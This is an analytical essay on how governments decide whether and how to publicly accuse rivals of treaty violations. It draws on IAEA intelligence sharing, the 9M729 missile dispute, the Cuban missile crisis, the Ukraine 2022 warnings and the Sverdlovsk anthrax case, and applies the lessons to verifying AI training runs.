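Until the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA mostly checked states' accounts of nuclear material at declared sites. After the war, inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, and the agency began to look for undeclared activities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a Washington think tank. The agency had no spies or satellites of its own, so it needed governments to tell it where to look, and they were more likely to do so if it could protect what they shared.

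In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested whether governments share more intelligence with the IAEA when it protects that intelligence better. They collected new data on disclosures to the agency and examined the full set of nuclear proliferation cases, using declassified files from the CIA and several other archives. They report that when the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, governments shared more and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The summary of their later chapter, *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), gives the same results.

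The increase in sharing is plausible, and the IAEA relies heavily on what governments share. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the agency learned of undeclared facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. But it is harder to show that better protection caused the increase. The agency's reforms coincided with the end of the Cold War, the shock over Iraq and wider powers for inspectors, any of which could have made governments more willing to share. The count of disclosures must also miss those that stayed completely secret.

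I would be even more careful with the fall in suspected facilities.

 It could mean that states built fewer secret plants, or that they hid them better.

A confidential channel also works only if governments use it in time. Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's secret reactor after Israel had bombed it, so inspectors had only the ruins to examine. The body also has to trust what it receives. In 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes to the Security Council, and the evidence turned out to be wrong. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), his presentation made the IAEA distrust such intelligence for years, which benefited Iran until the agency changed its director in 2009.

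Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that governments can direct inspectors towards their enemies and away from their friends by choosing which secrets to share. A state under scrutiny may reasonably ask who picked the target, and a body that keeps its evidence secret cannot fully answer. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, criticises the specialists who redesigned the IAEA's system for failing to explain the changes even to the agency's member states.

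No comparable body exists for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would create one whose staff would face criminal penalties for leaks. Until such a body exists, a government with secret evidence of an undisclosed training run can only approach the accused, its own allies or the public.

### When exposure encourages others to cheat

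Even a government with no source to protect may have a reason to stay silent. Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing a violation can weaken the rule the violator broke. They describe a pessimism mechanism, in which a state learns that many others cheat and may conclude that cheating carries little disgrace. They also describe a threat mechanism, in which a state learns that a particular rival is arming and may arm in self-defence.

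The game has three players, all states. A may break the rule, B is a neighbour that cannot see what A does, and E is an enforcer that can. If A cheats, E either hides the violation or publicises it and threatens punishment. A then decides whether to stop, and B decides whether to cheat too. B places value ω on keeping the rule, gets a net benefit b from having the weapon, and gains extra security d from matching an armed rival.

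If B knows that A has kept the rule, B keeps it as long as ω is greater than b. If B knows that A has broken it and will not stop, B keeps it only if ω is greater than b + d. Proof of A's cheating therefore changes B's decision only in this range:

b < ω < b + d

Below the range, B will arm whatever A does, and above it B never will. If B merely suspects A, with k as its estimate of the probability that A has cheated, the model's payoffs imply that B keeps the rule as long as:

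k < (ω − b) ÷ d

With hypothetical values of 6 for ω, 4 for b and 8 for d, B will tolerate a suspicion of up to 25%. If B thinks there is a 15% chance that A has a secret programme, it keeps the rule. If E then proves that the programme exists, k rises to 100% and B arms.

E should therefore hide a violation only if A would not give way under pressure and B would arm if shown proof but not on its existing suspicion alone. In the online appendix to *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson show that E never gains by concealing a violation that B can discover for itself. Commercial satellites make such discoveries more common. Lin-Greenberg notes in *Information Disclosure*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that these satellites mean governments no longer control whether information is disclosed. Washington could not have kept China's silo fields secret for long once private analysts could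 buy the images.

The model has two weaknesses. Carnegie and Carson assume that the value a state gets from keeping the rule does not depend on how many others keep it, but under the pessimism mechanism it does. Their algebra therefore supports only the threat mechanism. They also assume that E cannot publicise a violation that never happened, which rules out false accusations.

Their historical evidence covers 13 secret nuclear programmes. By their coding, the United States hid what it knew about five (Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and Iraq before 1990) and publicised the other eight, and all 13 decisions fit the theory. In the clearest example, Israel, American officials believed by 1969 that the country had a bomb and would not give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or their own bombs, and that countries further away would refuse to join the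 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", and in September 1969 Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the arsenal quiet.

Washington did not expect Brazil to give way either, but it did not hide the Brazilian programme because it saw little risk that Argentina, Brazil's main rival, would build a bomb in response. South Korea was different because it depended on American troops, trade and loans. In 1975 American officials quietly consulted the countries that might sell it nuclear technology and leaked their concerns to newspapers. In January 1976 Seoul suspended talks on a reprocessing plant, which could have supplied plutonium, and that December it suspended its formal weapons programme.

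These documents show that officials worried about publicity in the way the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence about public accusations, because Carnegie and Carson count telling a single foreign government in private as "publicity". They include South Korea on that basis, although Washington deliberately avoided official public criticism. They also use American silence about Pakistan's programme in 1978 to support both of their arguments. The draft book chapter presents it as an example of the fear of exposing sources, and the article as an example of the fear of encouraging others. Either explanation could be right, and Carnegie and Carson acknowledge in the article that the case has more than one sufficient explanation.

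Hiding violations also does long-term harm. If other states know that the enforcer sometimes conceals cheating, its silence no longer reassures them, and they may become suspicious enough to arm. Carnegie and Carson think the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, after years of American silence about it, may have helped persuade governments to give the IAEA more power.

The theory also assumes that the accuser wants to preserve the rule. An accuser that wants to escape the rule has a strong reason to publicise a violation, and Beijing alleged in February 2026 that Washington had this motive. There is no AI treaty to weaken, but a public charge that one army is secretly training a large model might still make another army feel threatened enough to start training its own.

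### Private talks between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission as a forum for complaints in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement limiting offensive missiles. Their delegations met in Geneva, usually twice a year, and kept their discussions private unless both sides agreed otherwise.

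In 1973 American satellites found silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields. If they were for missiles, they violated the interim agreement. The Soviet delegates said they were launch control posts, and further observation persuaded the Americans. The Soviets complained in turn that American crews were blocking the view from space by placing shelters over Minuteman missile silos during construction work. The Americans eventually made the shelters smaller. If either side had begun with a public charge, the other would have found it much harder to explain itself or change its practice without looking guilty.

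The commission had no inspectors, but it worked because each side had satellites to check the other's answers and wanted the agreements to last. Private talks can clear up an ambiguity, but they cannot make a government abandon something it has decided to keep, and the commission did much less well with a large radar that American intelligence found near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. The treaty did not allow an early-warning radar there, and the Soviets insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. President Reagan made the charge public in January 1984, and Moscow did not concede the violation until 1989.

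The United States and China have no such commission for AI, but either government could use the incident channel they agreed to in September 2026 to protest privately.

### Complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention gives its members two ways to raise a concern. Under Article V, members promise to consult one another about any problem, and they have agreed that any member can call a formal meeting of all members. Under Article VI, a member can take a complaint and its evidence to the UN Security Council, which can order an investigation unless one of its five permanent members vetoes it.

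Cuba used Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1997. On 21 October 1996, the crew of a Cuban airliner saw an American government plane releasing a mist over Matanzas province. In December, Cuba found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, on potatoes in the area, and it later accused the United States of dropping the insects. The United States said the plane was flying to Colombia to spray drug crops and its pilot had released smoke so the airliner would see him.

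The members met in Geneva in August 1997. That December the British chairman reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and much time had passed. The insect had already been spreading through the Caribbean, so its appearance in Cuba was weak evidence of an attack. Cuba got a hearing and a written American reply. It could not realistically have expected more from the Security Council, where the United States could have vetoed any investigation.

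Soon after invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia publicly accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and it also took the charge to international bodies. The United States had openly funded public health laboratories there since 2005, under a programme to secure dangerous germs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. A formal meeting in Geneva that August and September ended without agreement on the charge.

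In October Russia made the first ever complaint under the convention's Article VI and proposed that the Council's 15 members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

Both procedures gave the accuser months of official meetings in which to repeat its charge, whatever the quality of its evidence, without sending anyone to inspect a laboratory or a field. This makes them more useful for attracting attention than for finding out what happened.

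### The UN Secretary-General's investigations

The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons at the request of any member state. The General Assembly set out this power in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it in 1988. An investigation doesn't require a Council vote, so no permanent member can veto it. But the Secretary-General has no permanent team of inspectors and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate. The experts also need permission to enter the country.

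In March 2013 Syria asked for an investigation of an alleged chemical attack near Aleppo. Arguments over access delayed the investigators until August, and they were in Damascus when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck the suburb of Ghouta on 21 August. Less than four weeks later they confirmed that someone had used sarin there, but their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker.

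Cuba might have done better with this mechanism in 1997, since it alleged an attack on its own territory and could have let the experts in. The mechanism would not help with most accusations of covert AI development, because it covers the use of weapons and not their development.

 A hidden germ-weapons laboratory would fall outside it, and so would an undisclosed training run.

### The Kalahari test site

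In August 1977 governments used several of these options in turn within about two weeks. On 6 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington delivered a private message for President Carter. Moscow reported that its satellites had spotted preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert and asked for American help to stop it. The Soviets also approached Britain, France and West Germany. American intelligence soon photographed the site and judged that the warning was probably right.

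The charge became public within days, when the Soviet news agency TASS published it, while Western governments pressed South Africa through diplomats. On 22 August the French foreign minister warned publicly of serious consequences if South Africa went ahead. The next day Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to conduct a nuclear explosion, and the country abandoned the site.

The Soviet warning had several advantages that most accusations lack. The Americans could check it with their own satellites rather than having to trust Moscow. France had leverage because French companies were building South Africa's first nuclear power station. South Africa could cancel a test and deny that it had ever planned one, which was much easier than giving up its whole programme.

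South Africa kept the programme and went on to build six nuclear bombs, which it dismantled before President F. W. de Klerk revealed their existence in 1993. South African officials later said that in 1977 they did not yet have enough enriched uranium for a bomb and had planned a rehearsal without the uranium. If so, the satellite images had correctly shown a test site but could not show what would be put in the shaft.

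*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* codes South Africa's programme as one that the United States hid. That may describe American policy over the longer period, but it does not fit August 1977 well. That month the United States consulted other governments and its president spoke about the matter on television, and both would count as publicity under the article's definition.

### Conditions that favour each option

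- Silence makes sense if the accused would not stop, proof would push other states to copy it, and few outsiders could discover the violation themselves. It also suits a government whose source is still producing information it could not replace.
- A private protest is worth trying if there may be an innocent explanation, or if the accused can stop without confessing. The accuser needs time to wait for an answer and some way to check it.
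- Briefing allies helps most when they control something the accused needs, such as technology or loans, or can confirm the evidence with their own satellites.
- A confidential report suits secret evidence about a place that an international body has the right to ask about or visit, provided that the body can prevent leaks and the accused cannot block its work.
- A public charge is easiest to justify when private efforts have failed or would take too long, the evidence can be published without losing the source, and the audience can impose a cost on the accused. A government may also choose it because the story is about to leak.

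## Wording the charge and choosing how much evidence to publish

A government that decides to accuse another in public must also decide how strongly to word the charge and how much evidence to publish. One awkward question can discredit a charge that goes further than the evidence, but if the wording is too cautious, readers may not notice the accusation.

### How the State Department grades its findings

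The United States has the nearest thing to a standard vocabulary. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual report to Congress* section, the president must report to Congress by 15 April each year on how well countries, including the United States, are keeping their arms control commitments. The State Department writes the report in consultation with the secretaries of defence and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the director of national intelligence must agree to it. According to Arms Control Today's *Compliance Report Delays Continue*, the National Security Council also helps clear the text. A finding in the report therefore commits several agencies, whereas a speech may commit only the official who gives it and the people who approved the draft.

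The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the edition covering 2024, draws on intelligence, open sources, diplomacy and the accused countries' own explanations. Some of its findings appear only in secret annexes.

The drafters word a finding according to whether the commitment is legally binding and whether the United States has made a determination. They write "violation" when the United States has determined that a state acted contrary to a binding agreement. For a political commitment, such as a testing moratorium, they write that a state has failed to adhere to it. If the United States has reason to suspect a breach but has made no determination, they write of a "concern".

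The chapter on biological weapons uses most of this range. The department judges that North Korea and Russia have offensive programmes and are in violation. It raises a concern about Iran, which it believes still intends to research biological weapons, but it finds it hard to separate forbidden work from permitted medical research. It also raises a concern about Chinese toxin research with possible military uses. The department says it lacks the information to decide whether China destroyed the weapons programme it once had.

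The department defines a biological warfare programme as an effort that a country's leaders have approved, so a laboratory that could make a weapon does not count as a programme by itself. This partly explains the department's caution about Iran, because it does not know whether Iranian leaders have approved such an effort. In the same edition, the department says that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons, but it does not present this capability as a breach.

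The word "concern" can mean that the government is unsure what happened, or that it knows what happened but is unsure whether the rule forbids it. Readers often can't tell which is meant. Both kinds of doubt apply to very small nuclear tests.

The compliance report also covers only agreements and commitments in which the United States takes part, and it makes no findings that relate solely to the future. DiNanno's claim that China was preparing larger tests could not have been a finding on its own, however good the intelligence. An undisclosed training run for the Chinese army could not be a finding either, because no arms control agreement covers such runs.

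### Disputes over the findings

The State Department published two versions of the 2019 edition. Rebecca Hersman's *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control* (CSIS, 2020) recounts that critics attacked the April version for its politicised tone and disproportionate attention to Iran. In August the department issued a completely revised version, much closer to the technical style of earlier years. Hersman thought the summary of the 2020 edition continued that return to careful wording. But when a government rewrites its own findings within four months, any country it accuses can easily cite the revision in reply.

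The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* makes a different complaint about the 2020 edition, that the department offered little evidence and was collecting reasons to leave treaties. On China, the department had written that it "cannot rule out the possibility" of activities inconsistent with the testing moratorium, and had left the details to a classified annex. The phrase adds almost nothing, because it would be about as true if China were observing the moratorium. The United States could not rule out forbidden activity at most closed military sites in the world.

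The wording on Russia was harder to interpret. In the 2019 edition, the department said that Russia had "probably" conducted nuclear weapons-related tests between 1995 and 2018. In 2020 it wrote that Russia had conducted experiments that created nuclear yield, but that it did not know "how many, if any" supercritical experiments Russia had carried out in 2019. Kimball (2020) writes in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* that the department appeared to be retreating from its earlier claims. I think this is only partly right, because the doubt applies only to 2019, and the new wording on earlier years is, if anything, firmer.

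In its 2020 summary, the department accused China of blocking data from the test-ban organisation's monitoring stations on Chinese territory, a claim that an outside body could check. A spokeswoman for the organisation told The Wall Street Journal that the stations had stopped transmitting in 2018, after the testing and certification process ended, and had resumed in August 2019 once contracts with the Chinese operators were settled. China may still have had another motive, but the department should have mentioned this explanation. The evidence for the claims about Lop Nur stayed secret, and those claims drew only denials.

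Other critics have wanted bolder conclusions. Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity" and urged Congress to demand a more thorough analysis. An unclassified document can't easily satisfy them, because the facts that would justify firmer wording are often in the classified annex.

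No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by December 2026, almost eight months after the deadline. The department also skipped some years after 1999, when Congress merged the agency that used to write the report into the department. But this gap leaves the status of the charge against China unclear. In April 2025 the department reported no new issues over testing moratoria, only its older concerns, and ten months later DiNanno said without qualification that China had tested. The wording changed again after that speech. On 17 February Yeaw saw almost no alternative to an explosion, but six days later he called the event "a probable explosion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

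British intelligence analysts avoid some confusion about how likely they think a claim is by assigning numbers to their words. On their scale, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. The number may still be wrong, but readers know what the analysts meant and can later count how often such judgements came true.

### Levels of evidence

In *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, Dylan and Maguire (2022) separate raw intelligence, such as a satellite image or a recorded conversation, from finished assessments and from public statements based on them. For an accusation, it helps to divide the material further by what an outsider can do with it.

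| What the accuser publishes | What outsiders can do | What the accused may learn |
|---|---|---|
| A bare assertion | Weigh the accuser's record and motives | That somebody suspects it |
| A named system or place | Search images, documents and trade records | Which project the accuser has found |
| The method of cheating | Ask whether it would work and what traces it would leave | Which precautions failed |
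| Raw data | Look for forgery or an innocent explanation | How well the accuser can see or hear, and perhaps from where |
| Material others can test | Repeat the analysis | Often little, if the material was already public |

The February 2026 accusation against DeepSeek belongs in the second row because the official who made it named a chip and a region. The analysts who found China's missile silos used images that anyone could buy, so their claim belongs in the last row.

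Raw data often persuades people more than it should, because the accuser chooses which part to release. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Moscow at first denied any involvement. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, presented intercepted communications at a press conference, and the ambassador to the UN, Jeane Kirkpatrick, released recordings of the Soviet pilots. Moscow soon had to admit the shooting. The recordings were genuine, but some days later the State Department corrected its transcript to show that the pilot had reported firing cannon bursts before he launched his missiles. This gave some support to the Soviet claim about warning shots.

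Releasing raw data can also do serious harm by revealing intelligence capabilities. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, wanted to justify breaking relations with the Soviet Union after a police raid on its London trade mission had found little. He and his ministers quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament. Dylan and Maguire describe the telegrams as the government's only means of proving the charge. Moscow then changed to ciphers that British codebreakers could not read. In 2019 President Trump tweeted an unusually sharp photograph of an Iranian launch site, and amateur satellite watchers soon worked out which American satellite had probably taken it.

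An accuser can sometimes avoid exposing its original source by getting the same evidence from a second one. In 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Before Britain let the Americans publish it, an agent obtained the version that had passed through the telegraph office in Mexico City. The Germans could then believe that somebody had stolen the message there, and they kept using their codes.

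### The 9M729 missile

The American charge against Russia's 9M729 cruise missile rose through several of these levels over five years. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed about 2,600 missiles by May 1991. Inspections continued until the treaty's 13-year inspection period ended on 31 May 2001, but the ban had no end date. After inspections ended, each side had to rely on its own satellites and other remote intelligence collection, and on a joint commission that could discuss complaints but did not meet between 2003 and 2016.

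The United States began raising the missile with Russia in May 2013. In July 2014 it published its finding that Russia had broken its obligation not to possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched cruise missile of forbidden range, but it did not identify the missile. Russia was working on several similar ones, so outside analysts had to guess which one was meant, and Russian officials could say that they didn't know what the Americans were talking about.

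In November 2017 Christopher Ford, then on the staff of the National Security Council, publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. The name was hardly a secret by then. That March the head of Novator, which designed the missile, had spoken of its successful tests at an anniversary ceremony, according to the State Department's 2019 report, excerpted at length in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019). But naming the missile narrowed the dispute, because Russia now acknowledged that it existed and denied only that it could fly more than 500 kilometres.

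The American answer came on 30 November 2018, when Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, described how Russia had hidden the range. The department's 2019 report gives the fuller version:

1. Russian crews fired the missile from a fixed launcher at the Kapustin Yar test range, to distances well over 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed such flights for missiles that were not meant for use on land, such as naval ones.
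2. They later fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, but kept the flights under 500 kilometres. These could pass for tests of a permitted missile that Russia was developing at the same site.
3. Together the tests showed that the missile could fly the forbidden distance and that it worked from a truck.

Each kind of test looked lawful on its own, and together they proved a violation only if both used the same missile. The Americans did not publish the evidence that convinced them both did. An outsider could look for a fixed launcher in old satellite images of Kapustin Yar, but the images would not show which missile had been launched from it.

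Describing the method mostly helps by explaining why other evidence is missing. Suppose a hypothetical reader starts at even odds and thinks that, if the charge were true, there is an 80% chance someone would have seen the missile fly too far from a mobile launcher. Nobody has, so the odds fall to 1 to 5, a probability of 17%. If the reader then accepts that Russia deliberately avoided such flights and lowers the chance of a sighting to 10%, the odds recover to 9 to 10, or 47%. The explanation removes a reason for doubt but does not raise the odds above even. To do that, the accuser needs evidence that Russia really used the method.

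The department also listed evidence of motive. In October 2004 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty, and in 2007 President Putin complained about it publicly in Munich. These statements make it more plausible that Russia would cheat, but they don't show the range of any particular missile. A government that had openly asked to leave might also have been expected to keep asking instead of cheating.

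On 4 December 2018 the NATO foreign ministers endorsed the American finding. The allies had discussed the treaty in more than a dozen NATO meetings since 2013 and had seen intelligence that the public had not. Their endorsement was therefore some evidence for the finding, but weaker than the number of governments suggests, because many of them relied on the same American material. The Dutch government's position was more useful because it was closer to a second source. In November it had told its parliament that its own intelligence confirmed the missile's existence and range.

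On the same day, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called the missile a "material breach" of the treaty, a stronger charge than "violation", the word the United States had used for four years while pressing Russia to comply. A material breach is a breach of something essential to a treaty's purpose, and treaty law entitles the other party to respond by suspending its own obligations. Pompeo announced that the United States would do so in 60 days unless Russia returned to compliance.

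Russia made its most public attempt to answer the accusation on 23 January 2019, when officers showed journalists and foreign military attachés a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The United States did not attend. Visitors could see the size of the canister and the layout of the launcher, but they couldn't measure the missile's fuel, engine and weight, which determine its range. A specialist would have needed access to the missile's interior or its flight-test data. The display was therefore weak evidence against the accusation. Russia's refusal to give that access was also weak evidence for it, because Russia might have had legitimate military reasons to refuse.

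The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. The Federation of American Scientists objected that leaving freed Russia to deploy more of the missiles legally. Its analysts were severe critics of the administration and had not seen the secret evidence, but they still wrote that Russia had probably been violating the treaty.

On the public record, I think the American accusation was correct. It was specific and consistent for years, and at least one ally claimed to have confirmed it independently. But outsiders could never check the central fact, that one missile had flown in both kinds of test. The delay in publishing also made it easier for Russia to spend more than three years disputing which missile the Americans meant. By the end of 2018, American intelligence thought Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile, though earlier publication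 might not have prevented that. When the Americans did explain the method, Russian engineers learned that their disguise had failed, and probably that somebody could follow one type of missile from launcher to launcher.

### Photographs of Cuba at the UN

On 25 October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, showed the Security Council enlarged U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, had dismissed the American evidence as fake. Dylan and Maguire write that Stevenson wanted to undermine the Soviet denials and win support for Kennedy's naval "quarantine", or blockade, of the island. The United States had also briefed allied governments privately.

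The photographs identified the sites and showed launchers, vehicles and tents that had not been there before. Delegates could compare images of the same field taken on different dates, but they could not easily check the findings independently. Almost no other country could photograph Cuba from the air, and most delegates would not have recognised a missile trailer without the labels. American photo interpreters had relied on technical manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain. Stevenson could publish the pictures without mentioning Penkovsky. The pictures could not show whether nuclear warheads had arrived.

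Stevenson answered the charge of forgery by suggesting that Moscow ask Cuba to let a UN team visit the sites. This was a good offer because an inspection would have done the Americans great harm if the photographs were fake. Cuba never admitted the inspectors. But three days after Stevenson's offer, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the weapons, and Soviet ships carried the missiles away on deck, where American aircraft could photograph and count them.

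Publishing the photographs harmed intelligence work, as the CIA's later complaints show, but the U-2 itself was no longer a secret, because the Soviet Union had shot one down in 1960 and put its pilot on trial. The photographs revealed how much detail the cameras captured and which features had given the sites away. There was no comparable picture of the 9M729 to publish. A photograph of its launcher would have shown something that Russia, after 2017, did not deny having, whereas a photograph of a missile site in Cuba was damning whatever the missile's exact range.

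### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

From November 2021 the United States and Britain accused Russia of preparing to invade Ukraine, and over the next three months they released images of Russian troops, estimates of their number and claims about Russia's plans. Their officials remembered that in 2014 American intelligence agencies had stopped the White House from publicising intelligence about the unmarked Russian soldiers in Crimea.

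Some releases were much easier for outsiders to check than others. Commercial satellite images showed troops, field hospitals and bridging equipment, so newspapers and private analysts could confirm the build-up for themselves. They could not check claims about Russian intentions in the same way. In January the two governments said that Moscow planned to install a friendly government in Kyiv and to stage an incident as an excuse for war. Dylan and Maguire note that, apart from satellite images and confidential briefings to trusted journalists, most releases before the invasion were heavily edited statements without the intelligence behind them. On 3 February a State Department spokesman, Ned Price, said that Russia might film a fake Ukrainian attack using actors. When Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked to see the evidence, Price answered that he had just delivered it, although he had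 given only a detailed account with nothing that people outside the government could use to verify it.

French intelligence services could see the same troops as the Americans and British but assumed that Putin was bluffing. They distrusted the motives behind the American and British campaign, which was partly meant to change French policy, and the wrong claims about Iraq in 2003 added to their distrust. The Americans and British shared far more with their allies than in 2014, but they could not share their sources. General Éric Vidaud, the head of French military intelligence, later lost his job over the mistake. Germany's position changed more before the invasion. Its new chancellor, Olaf Scholz, had hoped in December for a fresh start with Moscow, but by mid-February he was warning of serious consequences and calling Russia's claim of genocide in the Donbas ridiculous.

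Russia invaded on 24 February, four days after the Beijing Winter Olympics ended. American and British officials had suggested that Putin would wait for the games to finish. Some news reports had named 16 February, but that day passed without an attack. American officials had also feared that Kyiv would fall within days, and it did not. But the main forecast, that Russia would invade, was right, and everyone could see that.

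The disclosures did not prevent the war, if that was their purpose, but they made it harder for Russia to present the invasion as a response to Ukrainian aggression. In late January the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that the warnings were causing panic and damaging the economy. Outsiders don't know how much the disclosures harmed intelligence collection. The two governments gave Russian investigators less to work with by releasing statements instead of intercepts, but anyone in Moscow who read an accurate account of a secret plan had good reason to start looking for a leak.

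These forecasts were quick to test because an invasion is visible and the governments had said roughly when it would come. If spring had passed without an invasion, most people would have concluded that the forecasts were wrong. The charge that Russia planned a fake video couldn't be tested in the same way. No film of the kind Price described became a pretext for the invasion, which could mean that the exposure worked or that the plan never existed. Even the forecast of an invasion could have become impossible to judge, because a warning that deters an attacker looks the same afterwards as a false alarm.

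Most charges about secret programmes resemble the one about the video. They allege that something hidden already exists, but give no date by which it must become visible. If another year passes and nobody sees a forbidden missile fly, the accuser can say that the accused is good at hiding it. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*, an October 2026 talk by Daryl Kimball, describes the American charges of very small Chinese and Russian nuclear tests as still not independently confirmed, and no coming event is certain to change that.

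An accuser can sometimes add a forecast to the charge. Suppose a government says that a company is conducting an undisclosed training run in a particular building, and predicts that the run will end by June and the building's electricity use will then drop sharply. Outsiders would have some reason to take the rest of the charge more seriously if the drop comes, and to doubt it if it does not. But the company will also read the prediction, and can delay the drop by keeping the chips busy with other work until July.

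## Judging whether an accuser should be believed

An accusation with no published evidence still carries some information, because somebody chose to make it. Its likelihood ratio is the probability that this accuser would make the accusation if it were true, divided by the probability that the same accuser would make it if it were false.

Suppose a government publicly accuses a neighbour of having a secret weapons programme. Before the accusation, a reader put the probability of such a programme at 20%. The reader thinks that if the programme exists, there is a 60% chance the government would accuse the neighbour publicly, since it might miss the programme or keep quiet to protect a source. If no programme exists, the reader puts the chance of an accusation at 5%. Out of 100 such neighbours, 20 would have a programme, and the government would accuse 12 of them. It would also accuse 4 of the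 80 that have none. So 12 of the 16 accusations would be true, and the reader should raise the probability of a programme from 20% to 75%.

If the government wants an excuse to leave a treaty, the reader might raise their estimate of the chance that it would accuse an innocent neighbour to 30%. At that rate, the government accuses 24 innocent neighbours along with the 12 guilty ones, and the probability that a charge is true falls to 33%.

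| Hypothetical accuser | Chance of charging the guilty | Chance of charging the innocent | Probability that a charge is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| Has a motive | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Has a motive and looks harder | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Careful, with perfect surveillance | 100% | 5% | 83% |
| Extremely careful | 60% | 1% | 94% |

An accuser's credibility depends mostly on how rarely it accuses the innocent. Perfect surveillance would raise the probability that the careful accuser's charge is true only from 75% to 83%, while cutting its rate of false charges to 1% would raise it to 94%. A charge can still be useful evidence when the accuser has a motive to make it, since even the accuser at 33% raised the reader's estimate from 20%. Beijing's claim that Washington accused it of nuclear testing so that the US could resume its own tests is a reason to raise the estimated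 chance of a false charge, as is the rivalry between American AI companies and the Chinese firms they accuse, though how far to raise it is a matter of judgement.

Honest accusers also make false charges, especially when they are nervous. In *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, a report for a NATO-accredited research centre, Nilsson (2025) describes how officials quickly presented some recent damage to cables and pipelines in the Baltic Sea as suspected Russian sabotage. Later investigations did not establish hostile intent. This could happen without anyone lying, because ships damage cables by accident and a government that expects sabotage will suspect it more often.

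An accuser's record is useful but easy to misuse. If three-quarters of a government's past charges proved true, that fraction already reflects how common guilt was among the countries it examined, so it isn't a likelihood ratio and shouldn't be multiplied by the prior odds. The charges that were eventually confirmed or refuted are also an unrepresentative sample, because finding out usually took a revolution, a war or an unusually open government.

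### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Two American charges against the Soviet Union, made less than two years apart, show how little an accuser's general reputation can settle.

In April and May 1979, anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock, killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city just east of the Urals. In January 1980 Possev, a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt, published an anonymous report of an explosion at a military site, a cloud of bacteria and about a thousand deaths. The American embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation in mid-March, and the Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. By then White House leaks had made Washington's accusation public, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988). Washington maintained from then on that spores had escaped from a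 germ-weapons plant, but it kept most of its evidence secret.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, had advised the American government's working group on the outbreak in 1980, and he spent years asking the Soviets for access. In April 1988 Soviet physicians presented their account to more than 200 American doctors, scientists and arms control specialists. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, said 64 of the intestinal patients had died, and showed photographs of diseased intestines. The region had a long history of anthrax in animals, and investigators had reportedly found contaminated meat in patients' refrigerators. In the journal of the Federation of American Scientists, Meselson called the account plausible and asked for further study. The Federation went further in the same issue, calling the evidence for the American charges "largely discredited".

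Meselson noted in his article that doctors can hardly tell eaten anthrax from inhaled anthrax by the symptoms, which was a reason to be more cautious. Descriptions of the patients' illness therefore barely favored either explanation (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Autopsies could distinguish the two better, but Soviet officials had chosen which photographs to bring.

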